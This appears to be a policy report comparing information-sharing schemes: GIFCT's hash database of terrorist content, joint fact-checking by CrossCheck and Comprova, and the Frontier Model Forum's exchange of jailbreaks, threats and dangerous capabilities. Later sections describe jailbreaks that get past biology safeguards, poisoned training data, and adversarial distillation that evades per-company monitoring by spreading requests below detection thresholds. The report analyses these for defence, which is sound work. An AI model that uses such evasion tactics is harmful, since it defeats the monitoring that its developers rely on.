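In a simplified version of the method, software shrinks a picture to a grid of 16 by 16 squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each darker one, which gives 256 digits. Brightening the whole picture changes hardly any digits, and adding a small logo in one corner changes a few. Two unrelated pictures differ in about half. A platform might count a picture as a match if it differs from a listed one in at most 30 digits. Raising the limit to 60 would catch more altered copies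 but also more innocent pictures, so moderators would have more to check. Cropping or mirroring a picture moves its contents to different squares, so a heavily edited copy can go undetected.

Suppose moderators at a large video platform find a recruitment film by a group on the United Nations sanctions list. They remove it, compute its hashes and add them to the database with a label for recruitment material. The entry contains nothing about the user who posted the film. The next day somebody uploads a lower-quality copy to a small file-sharing site. In the process that GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes, the site's software hashes the upload, checks it against the database and sends the match to a human moderator. A match does not remove anything by itself, so the moderator watches the film and decides whether it breaks the site's own rules. The moderator can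 also record in the database whether the entry and its label seem right.

### Who takes part and who pays

The database has grown slowly since GIFCT (2022) took charge of it, while membership has nearly doubled.

| | October 2022 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 | 39 |
| Members connected to the database | 12 | 23, including some still connecting |
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.4 million |
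| Distinct images, videos and texts | 370,000 | 408,000 |
| Hashes with feedback from other members | 1.6% | About 2% |

GIFCT's figures do not show how many members are small. Seven of the 23 names connected to the database belong to Meta, Google or Microsoft, because GIFCT counts services such as Instagram and LinkedIn separately from their owners. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site, and Yubo, a social app for young people, are much smaller. The figures also do not distinguish platforms that add hashes from those that only check against them. Platforms with specialist teams probably supply most of the entries, since all members can use a good entry once one platform adds it, as with a warning shared in an ISAC.

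Meta, Microsoft and YouTube provide the operating budget and hold the permanent seats on the board. The fourth founder, Twitter (now X), left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work. GIFCT received $3.8 million that year from members and outside donors, and it introduced compulsory dues. Membership still rose from 33 to 39, whereas MS-ISAC lost most of its members when it began to charge. But most of the new members were companies such as TikTok, Roblox and Snap, which can easily afford dues, so the growth is weak evidence of how small platforms will respond to them.

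### What a small platform has to show

Applicants must meet six conditions. A platform has to:

- ban terrorist or violent extremist activity in its published rules
- handle users' reports and appeals
- be willing to explore new technical tools
- publish regular figures on what it removes
- commit itself publicly to the UN's principles on business and human rights
- support civil society groups that challenge extremism

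A large company has lawyers and policy staff for this work. A site with five employees may never have written a transparency report.

GIFCT therefore funded free mentoring by Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative launched by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) reviewed applicants' human rights commitments. According to GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2023* (2024), 17 companies took part that year. Six improved their rules against terrorist activity, seven improved their tools for enforcing their rules, and four published their first transparency report. These changes protect users whether or not the company joins GIFCT. They also take time, since ten of the 17 companies had carried over from the year before.

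The arrangement with Tech Against Terrorism lasted until GIFCT redesigned the programme in the third quarter of 2024 (GIFCT, 2025). GIFCT's own staff now advise applicants and members and help draft policies and reports. They also search each applicant's platform for terrorist material and alert the company to any they find.

The conditions also exclude some platforms. Before GIFCT took over the database, 14 companies had access, including five that were not members. GIFCT let non-members keep access if they started an application, but all five lost it. The conditions give some assurance that a platform will treat its users fairly when it acts on a match. However, a platform that loses access still hosts terrorist content and becomes worse at finding it.

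The platforms with the most terrorist content may be the least likely to qualify for GIFCT membership. The OECD's *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online 2022* (2022) examined the 50 services that spread the most terrorist and violent extremist content, and 13 of them had no rule against it, so they would fail GIFCT's first condition for membership. Only 11 of the 50 were also among the 50 most popular services, which the OECD attributes to bad actors shifting to smaller services as larger ones tighten their moderation. This small overlap is better evidence of displacement than exists for AI models, though it doesn't prove that anyone moved. BSR pointed out the dilemma to GIFCT in 2022: the companies with the highest risk may also gain the most from membership.

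### What the database could not supply

A hash in the shared database means that somebody else judged a file to be terrorist content. Free software can do the matching, but a small platform still needs a rule that the file breaks, a moderator to review it and a way for the user to appeal. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), which summarises a discussion among its members and outside experts, warns that smaller platforms have less capacity to review what shared lists flag. A platform without enough moderators must either ignore matches or delete the files without reviewing them.

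GIFCT's spending reflects this. In 2025 it spent $1.2 million on supporting members and about $216,000 on the database and its response to attacks combined. Neither sum includes what the platforms spend on their own engineers and moderators. Mariusz Żurawek of JustPaste.it, quoted by GIFCT, valued both the database and the professional help that came with it from GIFCT's staff and more experienced members. Recipients may therefore need advice for years after a tool arrives, which qualifies the earlier argument for giving finished tools instead of money.

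Outsiders can't tell how much terrorist content platforms have removed using the database, because GIFCT publishes the number of hashes and their labels but not the number of matches or removals. BSR's 2021 human rights assessment recommended developing measures of how members use the database, and Thorley, then GIFCT's director of technology, accepted that counting hashes was not enough. Lantern, the Tech Coalition's comparable sharing programme against child sexual abuse, shows that companies can report more. The coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026) counts over 350,000 actions taken through Lantern against accounts, web addresses and content.

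### The Christchurch attack

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 51 people and broadcast the killing live on Facebook. The database could not stop the broadcast, because a new video has no hash until somebody finds it. Its criteria also covered only material from groups and people on the UN's list of al-Qaeda and Islamic State entities, and the gunman was a white supremacist acting alone, so GIFCT had to create a separate label for his video that day.

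People then cropped the video, re-recorded it from screens and added borders or logos. Each version that no longer resembled a listed one needed a new hash, and copies spread while companies were finding and listing the versions. Facebook reported removing about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, including about 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. The other roughly 300,000, or one in five, got onto the site before Facebook removed them. The company shared more than 800 visibly different versions through the database.

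By the end of 2025 the database held 90,772 hashes with the Christchurch label, almost 4% of the total. The number of different copies is smaller, because members may hash the same copy in several ways. Even so, a small platform could hardly have compiled so many entries for one attack on its own.

GIFCT responded by widening its criteria to cover recordings that attackers make of their own violence, and by creating an emergency procedure. When such a recording appears online, the board decides whether to activate the procedure. If it does, members can add hashes under a label for that attack. GIFCT activated its wider incident response 14 times in 2025, but only two activations, for stabbings in Finland and Russia, opened the database to new recordings. Members added 99 hashes after the stabbing in Finland and 6,652 after the one in Russia. A low count may mean that platforms caught the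 video early or that few people tried to spread it, so these counts don't show whether the response has become faster.

### Wrong entries and who controls the list

A shared list also spreads mistakes. In 2022 one member questioned two hashes added by another, which turned out to represent a music video with nothing violent or explicit in it. Until the contributor withdrew them, every connected platform could have received a false alarm about the video.

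Errors in the database do the most damage at the small platforms it is supposed to help. The standard answer is that each platform reviews its own matches, which protects users where there are enough moderators, but a platform that deletes matches without review will repeat the database's mistakes. Even a correct hash can lead a platform to remove a legitimate post, because it identifies the material but not the purpose for which somebody posts it. A human rights group that uploads an execution video as evidence triggers the same match as a supporter of the killers. The Global Network Initiative notes that such evidence may be impossible to recover after removal.

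The database's error rate is unknown. In 2022, GIFCT found that members disputed whether 6% of the hashes with feedback met the criteria, which is about 2,000 hashes, or 0.1% of the database. But members had commented on fewer than 2% of hashes, and had not chosen them at random. By the end of 2023, disputes over the criteria had fallen below 0.01% of hashes with feedback, though members still disagreed about the labels on 5%. GIFCT also asked several members to check random samples of their own entries. They found very few mistakes, but GIFCT couldn't check the entries itself because it doesn't hold the original images and videos.

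Governments, researchers and users whose posts are removed have no access to the database. Some secrecy is justified, because a propagandist with the list could keep editing a video until it no longer matched. In 2024, GIFCT let researchers from START, a terrorism research centre, lead a review of the database with members and six government and civil society organisations. They could assess the criteria and how members use the list, but such a review does not replace an audit of the entries. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion wanted independent oversight and a way for users to challenge wrongful removals. One participant added that refusing to use such lists probably carried larger risks to human rights, particularly where children need protection or violence could be prevented.

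Critics also object that a few large American companies define terrorism for everyone else. The founding companies still hold most of the board, and the first two elected seats, for 2026, went to Discord and Twitch, neither of which is small. The entries reflect the original criteria. Only about 1,000 hashes had an ideology label in 2022, but 97% of those labels were for Islamist extremism and under 2% for white supremacy. GIFCT acknowledged that many of those it consulted thought the narrow scope reflected bias in counter-terrorism generally, and it extended the criteria to attackers' manifestos of any ideology.

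GIFCT's criteria are often narrower than members' own rules, and members don't have to remove what the database flags. A large platform can have its own experts decide what to remove, but a small one that adopts the list because it has no experts will in practice adopt the list's definitions too.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to share

A platform can use a hash to recognise a film without being able to show it, but a developer that receives a jailbreak has a working attack and must run it to find out whether its own model is vulnerable. Sharing hazardous test questions carries a similar risk, because a question about why a pathogen culture failed can reveal which steps are difficult, and the answer key may contain the knowledge needed to complete them.

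The fingerprint's advantage is large but not absolute. GIFCT says publicly that nobody can reconstruct the original from a hash, but Thorley mentioned signs that AI could partly reverse some hashing methods. Even a successful reconstruction would yield an image that terrorists had already published.

AI developers could hash jailbreaks, much as GIFCT hashes the text of manifestos. A company that hosts its own model could then recognise a reported prompt, or a close copy, without learning its wording in advance. But an attacker can translate or rephrase a prompt and keep its effect, so a prompt has far more possible versions than a video. A developer also can't retrain its model on a hash, and an open-weight builder has no traffic to check. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025 but is not connected to the database. Most of the members that are connected deal with content that users post.

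GIFCT faces a milder form of the same problem as its members begin to share more than hashes. Their investigators want to exchange other signals, which can include web addresses and usernames, and GIFCT has drafted a non-disclosure agreement to cover this. GIFCT also restricts access to some of its research. *GIFCT Partners with UK Home Office on File Sharing Report* (Mellea and G., 2026) gives the main findings of a study of how terrorists exploit file-sharing services, but only members can read the full report, so a small file-sharing service that has not yet met the six conditions can read only the summary.

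## Newsrooms that pooled their fact-checking

A platform that receives a hash from GIFCT still needs someone who can judge the file. Newsrooms have also tried sharing the judging. First Draft, a nonprofit that taught journalists to verify online material, organised CrossCheck before elections in France in 2017 and Comprova before elections in Brazil in 2018. In both projects, reporters from competing outlets investigated online rumours together and published a finding only after other newsrooms had checked the work and added their logos to it.

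| | CrossCheck | Comprova (first round) |
|---|---|---|
| Newsrooms | 33 | 24 |
| Period | 27 February to 5 May 2017 | 12 weeks, ending 28 October 2018 |
| Joint reports | 67 | 146 |
| Partners' own articles based on them | 276 | 1,750 |
| Sign-off before publication | Two newsrooms, then a final review by the news agency AFP | Three newsrooms |
| Money and help | Google paid for the website, training and extra staff; Facebook paid for advertising | Google and Facebook supported the project; Facebook and Twitter gave advertising credits |

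These figures come from two evaluations, *The Impact of CrossCheck on Journalists & the Audience* (Smyrnaios, Chauvet and Marty, 2017) and *An Evaluation of the Impact of a Collaborative Journalism Project* (Dias, Pimenta and colleagues, 2019). The Council of Europe (2017) counted 64 CrossCheck reports rather than 67.

### Six days on one rumour

Three days before the first round of Brazil's 2018 election, Hugo Cesar Hoeschl, who described himself as an expert in electoral statistics, said in a YouTube video that the probability of fraud in the previous presidential election was 73.14%. He relied on Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers that auditors use to look for accounting fraud. He promised to apply it to the coming vote.

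Comprova learned of rumours from its partners' monitoring and from a public WhatsApp number, which brought in 67,870 new tips over the 12 weeks. The video arrived by both routes on Friday 5 October. An assistant editor opened a shared online document and asked in the project's group chat who wanted to investigate. By five that afternoon, four newsrooms had volunteered: AFP's Brazilian service, the radio network BandNews FM, the news site UOL and the regional outlet Gazeta Online. They divided the work, which included tracing the 73.14% figure, looking into Hoeschl's background and asking statisticians whether the method suited elections.

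The electoral court issued a statement that day that didn't answer all of Hoeschl's claims. A fact-checking service owned by the media group Globo labelled the video fake on Saturday, relying mainly on that statement. Comprova's reporters wanted more than the statement, although one admitted to being lost in the subject. They interviewed six specialists and learned that the Organization of American States rejects Benford's law as a way to audit elections. The only source they found for the 73.14% figure was an 11-page paper Hoeschl had co-written.

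By Wednesday the shared document had reached 30 pages. The editors condensed it into a report and opened it to the other newsrooms, whose reporters reordered the verdicts and caught misspellings of Hoeschl's name. Eleven newsrooms signed, and Comprova published the report at 7:54 that evening for all partners to use. Simple rumours took much less work. In France, a reporter at Le Monde could check one alone and then ask in the group chat for other newsrooms' logos.

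By then, three days had passed since the first round, and the video had more than two million views. Comprova's editor was certain that the report had stopped the theory from spreading. Hoeschl's next video drew a much smaller audience, with about 470,000 views by the time of the evaluation. But his claims appealed mainly to Jair Bolsonaro's supporters, who had less reason to dispute the result after Bolsonaro won the election.

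### How sign-off helped smaller newsrooms

First Draft designed the method partly for local newsrooms, which often have their readers' trust but no staff for fact-checking. To collect other newsrooms' logos, a reporter had to set out every step so that a competitor could follow and question it. On CrossCheck's online form, reporters recorded whether an item was in its original state, who had made it and when, and what independent evidence supported it. A local reporter who filled in the form or reviewed somebody else's could see how specialists at AFP or Le Monde worked.

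In one Comprova case, three newsrooms established that the trucks in a pro-Bolsonaro motorcade belonged to a tourism company, although they still carried an old army emblem. The draft headline called them "Army trucks" in quotation marks. During review, a journalist who had not worked on the story objected, and another suggested a headline stating that the trucks did not belong to the army. Twelve partners signed the new version. The journalist who had objected then asked how "false" differed from "misleading", and by the next morning the editor had written definitions of every label for the whole group.

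Journalists at small outlets also believed that their outlets gained credibility from having their work appear beside the logos of national titles. In return, the small outlets supplied local knowledge. French regional newsrooms, for example, contributed most when a rumour concerned their area.

Newsrooms still needed staff time to take part. Comprova gave grants to the 12 newsrooms that asked for them, and one used its grant to hire a freelancer so that its reporter could work on the project.

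Neither project had to correct a report. Sign-off probably helped, and so did the choice of subjects. Comprova dropped about 50 investigations, a quarter of those it worked on, because the evidence fell short of its standard. One concerned a claim that a woman in a video was related to a candidate, which neither side could prove or disprove.

### What the journalists reported

Smyrnaios and colleagues interviewed 16 journalists, editors and organisers a few weeks after CrossCheck ended. For Comprova, Pimenta conducted 42 interviews with 26 people, some at the start of the project and some just after it. In both countries journalists described learning new techniques, including some who had fact-checked before. French participants said that using the tools daily on real cases was a powerful way to learn them, and some Brazilian reporters became their newsroom's adviser on verification. These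 findings all rest on self-report, and neither evaluation tested journalists' skills before and after the project or compared small newsrooms with large ones.

The evidence on rivalry also comes mostly from interviews, but what people did supports it. French journalists were sceptical about working together when they first met, according to Online Journalism Awards' *CrossCheck France*. Only two of the eight newsrooms at the first Brazilian meeting showed interest in joining. Once the project was running, a board of ten newsrooms was available to settle disputes but never had to. Twelve of the 13 reporters interviewed at the end were willing to do it again.

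French participants said they lost little by sharing a debunked rumour because nobody treats one as a scoop. Alarm about the 2016 American election also helped. First Draft had less success getting newsrooms to collaborate around the British and German elections of 2017, so the French result may have depended on circumstances at the time.

The evaluators were not independent. First Draft commissioned the French study, Google paid for it, and Chauvet had worked as a CrossCheck editor. Pimenta had helped build Comprova and acknowledged that journalists might have been reluctant to criticise it to her.

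### What readers believed

CrossCheck's evidence on readers is thin. It comes from 29 survey respondents and seven interviewees, all of whom had already engaged with the project. They said that having so many outlets behind a report made it more credible, but one said CrossCheck had taught them "to distrust everything".

Comprova's survey was larger, with 715 replies, but respondents chose to take part after seeing a link on Comprova's or its partners' pages. About 80% agreed at least partly that they could trust Comprova. On a separate question, 32% agreed that it was biased and 30% disagreed, a poor result given that most respondents followed the project.

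Dias and colleagues also ran an experiment with 511 Brazilian adults from online panels. Each person watched one of two videos and then read Comprova's report on it. One video misrepresented a Christian march in Jerusalem as a demonstration for Bolsonaro. Viewers' belief in it, which they rated from 1 (completely false) to 11 (completely true), fell from 6.81 to 5.50 after they read the report. The other video correctly described court rulings against Bolsonaro, and belief in it rose from 6.82 to 7.24.

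The reports therefore made people's beliefs slightly more accurate. However, the experiment had no group without a report, it measured beliefs immediately afterward, and participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The number of logos on a report had no detectable effect on belief or on Comprova's credibility. This contradicts what the French readers said and is better evidence than their impressions, although a sample of 511 could miss a small effect. On this evidence, the case for joint sign-off rests more on the mistakes reviewers catch and what they learn than on how the logos look to outsiders.

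### Overwork and unwanted publicity

Newsrooms contributed unevenly to CrossCheck. AFP was heavily involved from the start, and some participants feared that "freeloaders" would publish the results without helping. One journalist later judged that fear unfounded, because contributions rose and fell with the news. Others blamed the unevenness on managers who gave their reporters no time for the project.

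In Brazil, Comprova's most active reporters worked late into the evening on top of their normal jobs, and one did all their Comprova work in their free time. Relying on borrowed staff also left gaps. After an attacker stabbed Bolsonaro in September 2018, Comprova did little over the following weekend because its editor couldn't simply summon people from other newsrooms.

Debunking a rumour can introduce it to people who had never heard it, so both projects ignored rumours that few people had seen. CrossCheck's participants never agreed on a threshold and debated each case. They also found that their reports were spreading fabricated posts further, because social media automatically displayed screenshots of the posts with each report. AFP designed a graphic template to reduce the problem.

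Comprova later dropped labels such as "false" and began to write headlines that state the truth without repeating the lie, according to GIJN's *Brazilian Fact-Check Project Shifts Strategy to Fight Misinformation*. Comprova's editors had concluded that the labels put off the people most affected by misinformation. Comprova has not always followed this practice. The headline of its October 2026 report, *É falso áudio de suposto membro da equipe de Flávio Bolsonaro*, opens with "It is false".

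### Who keeps the work going

CrossCheck ended with the French election, although its participants wanted to continue, but Comprova survived. Its host is Abraji, the Brazilian Association of Investigative Journalism, which had the standing to bring rivals together and did not compete with them for stories. First Draft has since closed, but Comprova published 220 reports in 2023, according to Abraji's *Comprova Project*, and 42 outlets were working on the October 2026 election (Projeto Comprova, 2026). Comprova now requires at least three newsrooms outside an investigation to approve the report. In 2018, a newsroom that had investigated a rumour could also sign the report, as UOL did with the Hoeschl video.

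Technology companies have supported Comprova throughout. MercoPress' *Google announces anti-fake news projects in Brazil* (2023) reported that Google was extending five years of work with Abraji on the project. O Popular reported that Google also financed Comprova's app (2022) and that TikTok backs a newer training programme on online scams. French participants reported no interference by Google or Facebook in their findings, but worried about depending on companies whose services carried most of the rumours.

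Comprova also needed those companies to reach readers. In 2018 its Facebook page had about 136,000 followers, who leaned to the left, while advertisements bought with donated credits reached nearly seven million people. Many Brazilian phone plans included free use of WhatsApp and Facebook, where rumours spread, but charged customers for opening other websites, including the one with Comprova's corrections. Abraji announced in *Em medida contra a desinformação eleitoral, Projeto Comprova poderá ser acessado* that access to Comprova's site would be free from 72 hours before the first round of the 2026 election until 24 hours after it.

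In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would stop paying outside organisations to fact-check posts in the United States and would rely on notes written by users instead. The American fact-checkers it had paid lost that income and had no say in the decision. The decision did not cover Brazil, where Comprova was still running in 2026, with 42 outlets. Other collaborations have also formed. Meio & Mensagem's *Agências e veículos de jornalismo se unem para combater desinformação* (2026) describes a second Brazilian coalition, which fact-checking agencies and news outlets set up for the same election. But a project that relies on a few technology companies could lose its support as suddenly as the American fact-checkers did, or as MS-ISAC did when its federal grant ended.

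### What AI developers could copy

Joint sign-off would suit evaluation results and red-team findings. If two or three developers repeated a test before circulating the result, they could discard findings that came from a badly written question or a lucky attempt. A small developer among them would learn how an experienced team runs such a test. Joint sign-off would be too slow for warnings about an ongoing attack. An ISAC can send those out after one analyst has checked them.

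Repeating a test is also harder than repeating a fact-check, which a reporter can usually do with public records and a telephone. A small developer needs access to the model, computing power and, for a test on pathogens, a biologist to mark the answers. A sponsor would have to provide these, or pay for an engineer to spend some months with a frontier developer's red team while somebody else covers the engineer's job, as Comprova's grants did for reporters. Neither the host nor any organisation that grades findings for several AI companies should have a model of its own to sell.

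Publishing each report rewarded the partner newsrooms with traffic and public credit, and it let anyone who spotted a mistake point it out. A developer that helps confirm a dangerous jailbreak gets no public credit while the finding stays secret, so it has more reason to leave the work to others. Comprova could show a draft to every partner without risk, but a working jailbreak should go to only two or three vetted reviewers.

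When Comprova ignored a rumour that few people had seen, the rumour often did little harm. But if a developer keeps quiet about a little-known jailbreak, every other vulnerable model stays exposed, so the developer has to warn the makers of those models privately.

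## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Six large companies already send one another private warnings about jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. At first, the Forum made sure that researchers at each company knew what the others had published, such as Anthropic's findings on several jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. It then worked with the companies' experts and lawyers for about a year to settle what the companies could share in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the result, a voluntary agreement that all six companies signed in March 2025.

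### What members may share and what they may do with it

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or get unauthorised access to it | Who the attackers are, how they get in, what technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, acting without human direction |

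Suppose a red team at one company finds prompts that get past its model's biology safeguards. The company can share the prompts, which count as a vulnerability, and signs of accounts that have used them, which count as a threat. If the model's answers are better than a specialist's, the company can report that as a capability of concern.

The other five may use what they receive in nine ways, which the Forum listed in May 2026 in an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

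- detecting threats and building up threat intelligence, such as profiles of attackers
- developing safer models, for example by generating training examples that close a known gap
- preparing plans for responding to incidents
- designing safety and security evaluations, including red-teaming exercises
- strengthening safeguards against known attacks
- carrying out safety research
- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
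- improving systems that watch for misuse or unauthorised access
- finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems

A company that receives the biology prompts may therefore train its model to refuse them and add them to its tests. It is not allowed to improve its products using a rival's report of a new capability. Without that limit, few companies would report capabilities of concern, because knowing what a competitor's unreleased model can do is commercially valuable.

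The nine uses do not include warning another developer, so a company that learned of the prompts through the Forum has no listed basis for telling a start-up whose model is vulnerable to the same ones. The company that discovered the prompts could presumably still warn the start-up.

The Forum has built legal and technical systems to keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it describes them only in outline. FS-ISAC, by contrast, publishes its operating rules.

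### What the companies exchanged in the first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, meaning questions that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. It had also prepared datasets for testing whether models follow this guidance. In May the Forum said that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements across the member firms.

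The Forum's reports do not state how many jailbreaks the companies shared, how many each contributed, or which safeguards improved as a result. Readers therefore cannot tell whether members share warnings daily or have exchanged only a few files. GIFCT's figures also have gaps, but they include the number of hashes in its database. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the prompts, but publishing a total would reveal nothing sensitive. The best evidence available to outsiders that members find the channel useful is that three of them have since extended it to cover the copying of their models.

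### A club that small developers cannot join

The Forum's agreement is a club good with unusually strict membership conditions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* says a firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a documented record of safety work, and clearly intend to contribute. A small platform could meet GIFCT's conditions with some months of free mentoring, but mentoring can't give a ten-person company the resources to train a frontier model.

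The condition about contributing deals with free-riding, which seems to have been common among MS-ISAC's members. The Forum avoids it by admitting only firms that can find jailbreaks themselves. Its board has one executive from each of the six companies, and its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the members supplied all of the 2025 revenue, they paid an average of $500,000 each, about 50 times what FS-ISAC collects per member.

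The Forum's membership has not changed. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, counted six members in his testimony to a congressional subcommittee on 4 June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*), and the news listed among the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* in early September included no new member since Amazon and Meta. The members include Meta, Google and OpenAI, which have all released open models, but no small or Chinese open-weight builders.

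In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also hoped to distribute tools that would help other developers but are too hazardous to publish. By early September it had announced neither an outside participant nor a first recipient of the tools. A pilot could have begun without an announcement, but even if it were going well, small developers would have to wait because the Forum plans to start with other frontier companies.

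Outsiders do benefit from some of the Forum's work. It publishes guidance on subjects such as protecting AI agents from attack and testing models in several languages, and in November 2026 it proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026). Its founding members and several philanthropists also pay for the AI Safety Fund, which has awarded more than $9 million in two rounds of grants. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, with laboratory photographs, on solving problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can obtain the test. It does transfer some safety capacity, although a developer whose model scores highly still has to work out what to do about it.

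### Why the Forum keeps the agreement narrow

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum explained that it was not trying to arrange broad sharing across the AI field. One reason is that companies will stop reporting weaknesses if they fear that a regulator will punish them, a competitor will profit or somebody will sue. Another is that a channel covering every AI problem for every kind of developer would bury the few urgent warnings. A small, well-defined exchange brings together the teams that build the fixes.

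A third reason is that the content is hazardous, and more recipients make a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a given file within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients and about 63% with 100. A leak would also do more harm than one from GIFCT's database, because jailbreaks, unlike hashes, are ready for use.

The agreement leaves out the developers least able to find weaknesses on their own. The Forum's brief warns in general terms of a problem that small AI developers now face: "under-sharing that fails to reach stakeholders who most need it". It attributes this to nobody having clear responsibility for receiving a given type of information.

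Trust and relevance are better reasons to limit who contributes information than to limit who receives it. The Forum could send outsiders anonymized remedies, as an AI-ISAC might, without admitting them to its meetings or showing them its members' secrets. The warnings are relevant beyond the largest companies, since open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 now have dangerous abilities too. The risk of leaks is a harder objection to answer, but it applies more to attack prompts than to remedies. In a 2025 brief on biology evaluations, the Forum distinguished between results to publish, results to share with trusted expert networks, and results to keep private. Those trusted networks could include vetted small developers.

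Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels, one of which he runs, instead of creating new ones, because building on established relationships is quicker. His advice makes sense for power companies and hospitals, which have ISACs, but small AI developers have no equivalent to strengthen.

### Using the channel against distillation

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to use the Forum to stop Chinese competitors copying their models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The technique at issue is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*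 (2026) uses the word "adversarial" for distillation through covert or indirect access, often in breach of the teacher's terms of use.

Pooling information helps because a careful copier spreads its requests across companies. If three companies each investigate any customer who sends more than 250,000 unusual requests a month, a copier can send 200,000 to each without being investigated. The companies would notice the combined 600,000 requests if they compared the accounts' payment details or network addresses. It is uncertain how far they can go in comparing customers. In FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), the analyst Jack Burnham expected antitrust law to make them cautious.

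The agreement permits members to use shared information only for safety and security, so it matters whether distillation is a safety problem or just a commercial one. The Forum argues, plausibly, that a student model acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A student trained on thousands of answers to programming questions learns to program, but it learns to refuse dangerous requests only if the training data contain refusals. Safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers and account monitoring, do not pass to the student. However, the student's developer can add its own safeguards. The Forum's brief supports its claim with reasoning but no measurements, and words it more cautiously than Meserole did before Congress.

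The figures from the first section show when stopping distillation does more good than sharing safeguards. Model B had a capability of 70 and blocked 20% of misuse, which left an attacker with 56. If distillation raises B's capability to 90, the attacker gets 72 and can also carry out the task that needed 80.

| What happens to B | B's safeguards stay in place | Users delete B's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
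| No distillation, no help with safeguards | 56 | 70 |
| Distillation, no help with safeguards | 72 | 90 |
| Distillation, and help that raises B's block rate to 90% | 9 | 90 |

Helping with B's safeguards achieves far more than preventing the copying if B runs on its developer's servers. But if B's weights are public and its users delete the safeguards, only limiting B's capability reduces the harm. The Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights, so the Forum has a respectable safety argument for acting against distillation, though its members also have an obvious commercial interest in doing so.

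### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, endorsed this kind of cooperation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies got around geographic restrictions through intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. They regard distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and allege, for instance, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

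The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The error casts doubt on the details of the list but does not settle whether the copying took place.

China rejected the accusation the next day. The foreign ministry urged Washington to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited China's progress to its own technological strength and called for more cooperation. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, the commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that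 American companies also use. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its scale and to the use of intermediaries to get around the owners' terms. A general defence of distillation does not address those objections. The charge of a double standard would be stronger if American companies had obtained a rival's outputs in the same way.

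Because of the dispute, frontier developers now treat some of the most important open-weight builders as adversaries. A warning that led to better safeguards on Kimi or Qwen could protect people in every country. Anthropic could block Moonshot from copying Claude and still warn it about a jailbreak that works on Kimi, since both would limit misuse. But the Forum's channel includes no Chinese company, and after the advisory, an American firm that helped one would face scrutiny in the United States.

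Efforts to stop distillation could also hurt small developers elsewhere. The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. A start-up that buys access to run a large safety evaluation could look much the same. It would then unknowingly receive degraded answers, and its test results would be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its distillation brief that every method it describes also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. If companies share their suspicions as well as their evidence, one false alarm could affect a start-up's access to several leading models.

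### New plans from industry and the White House

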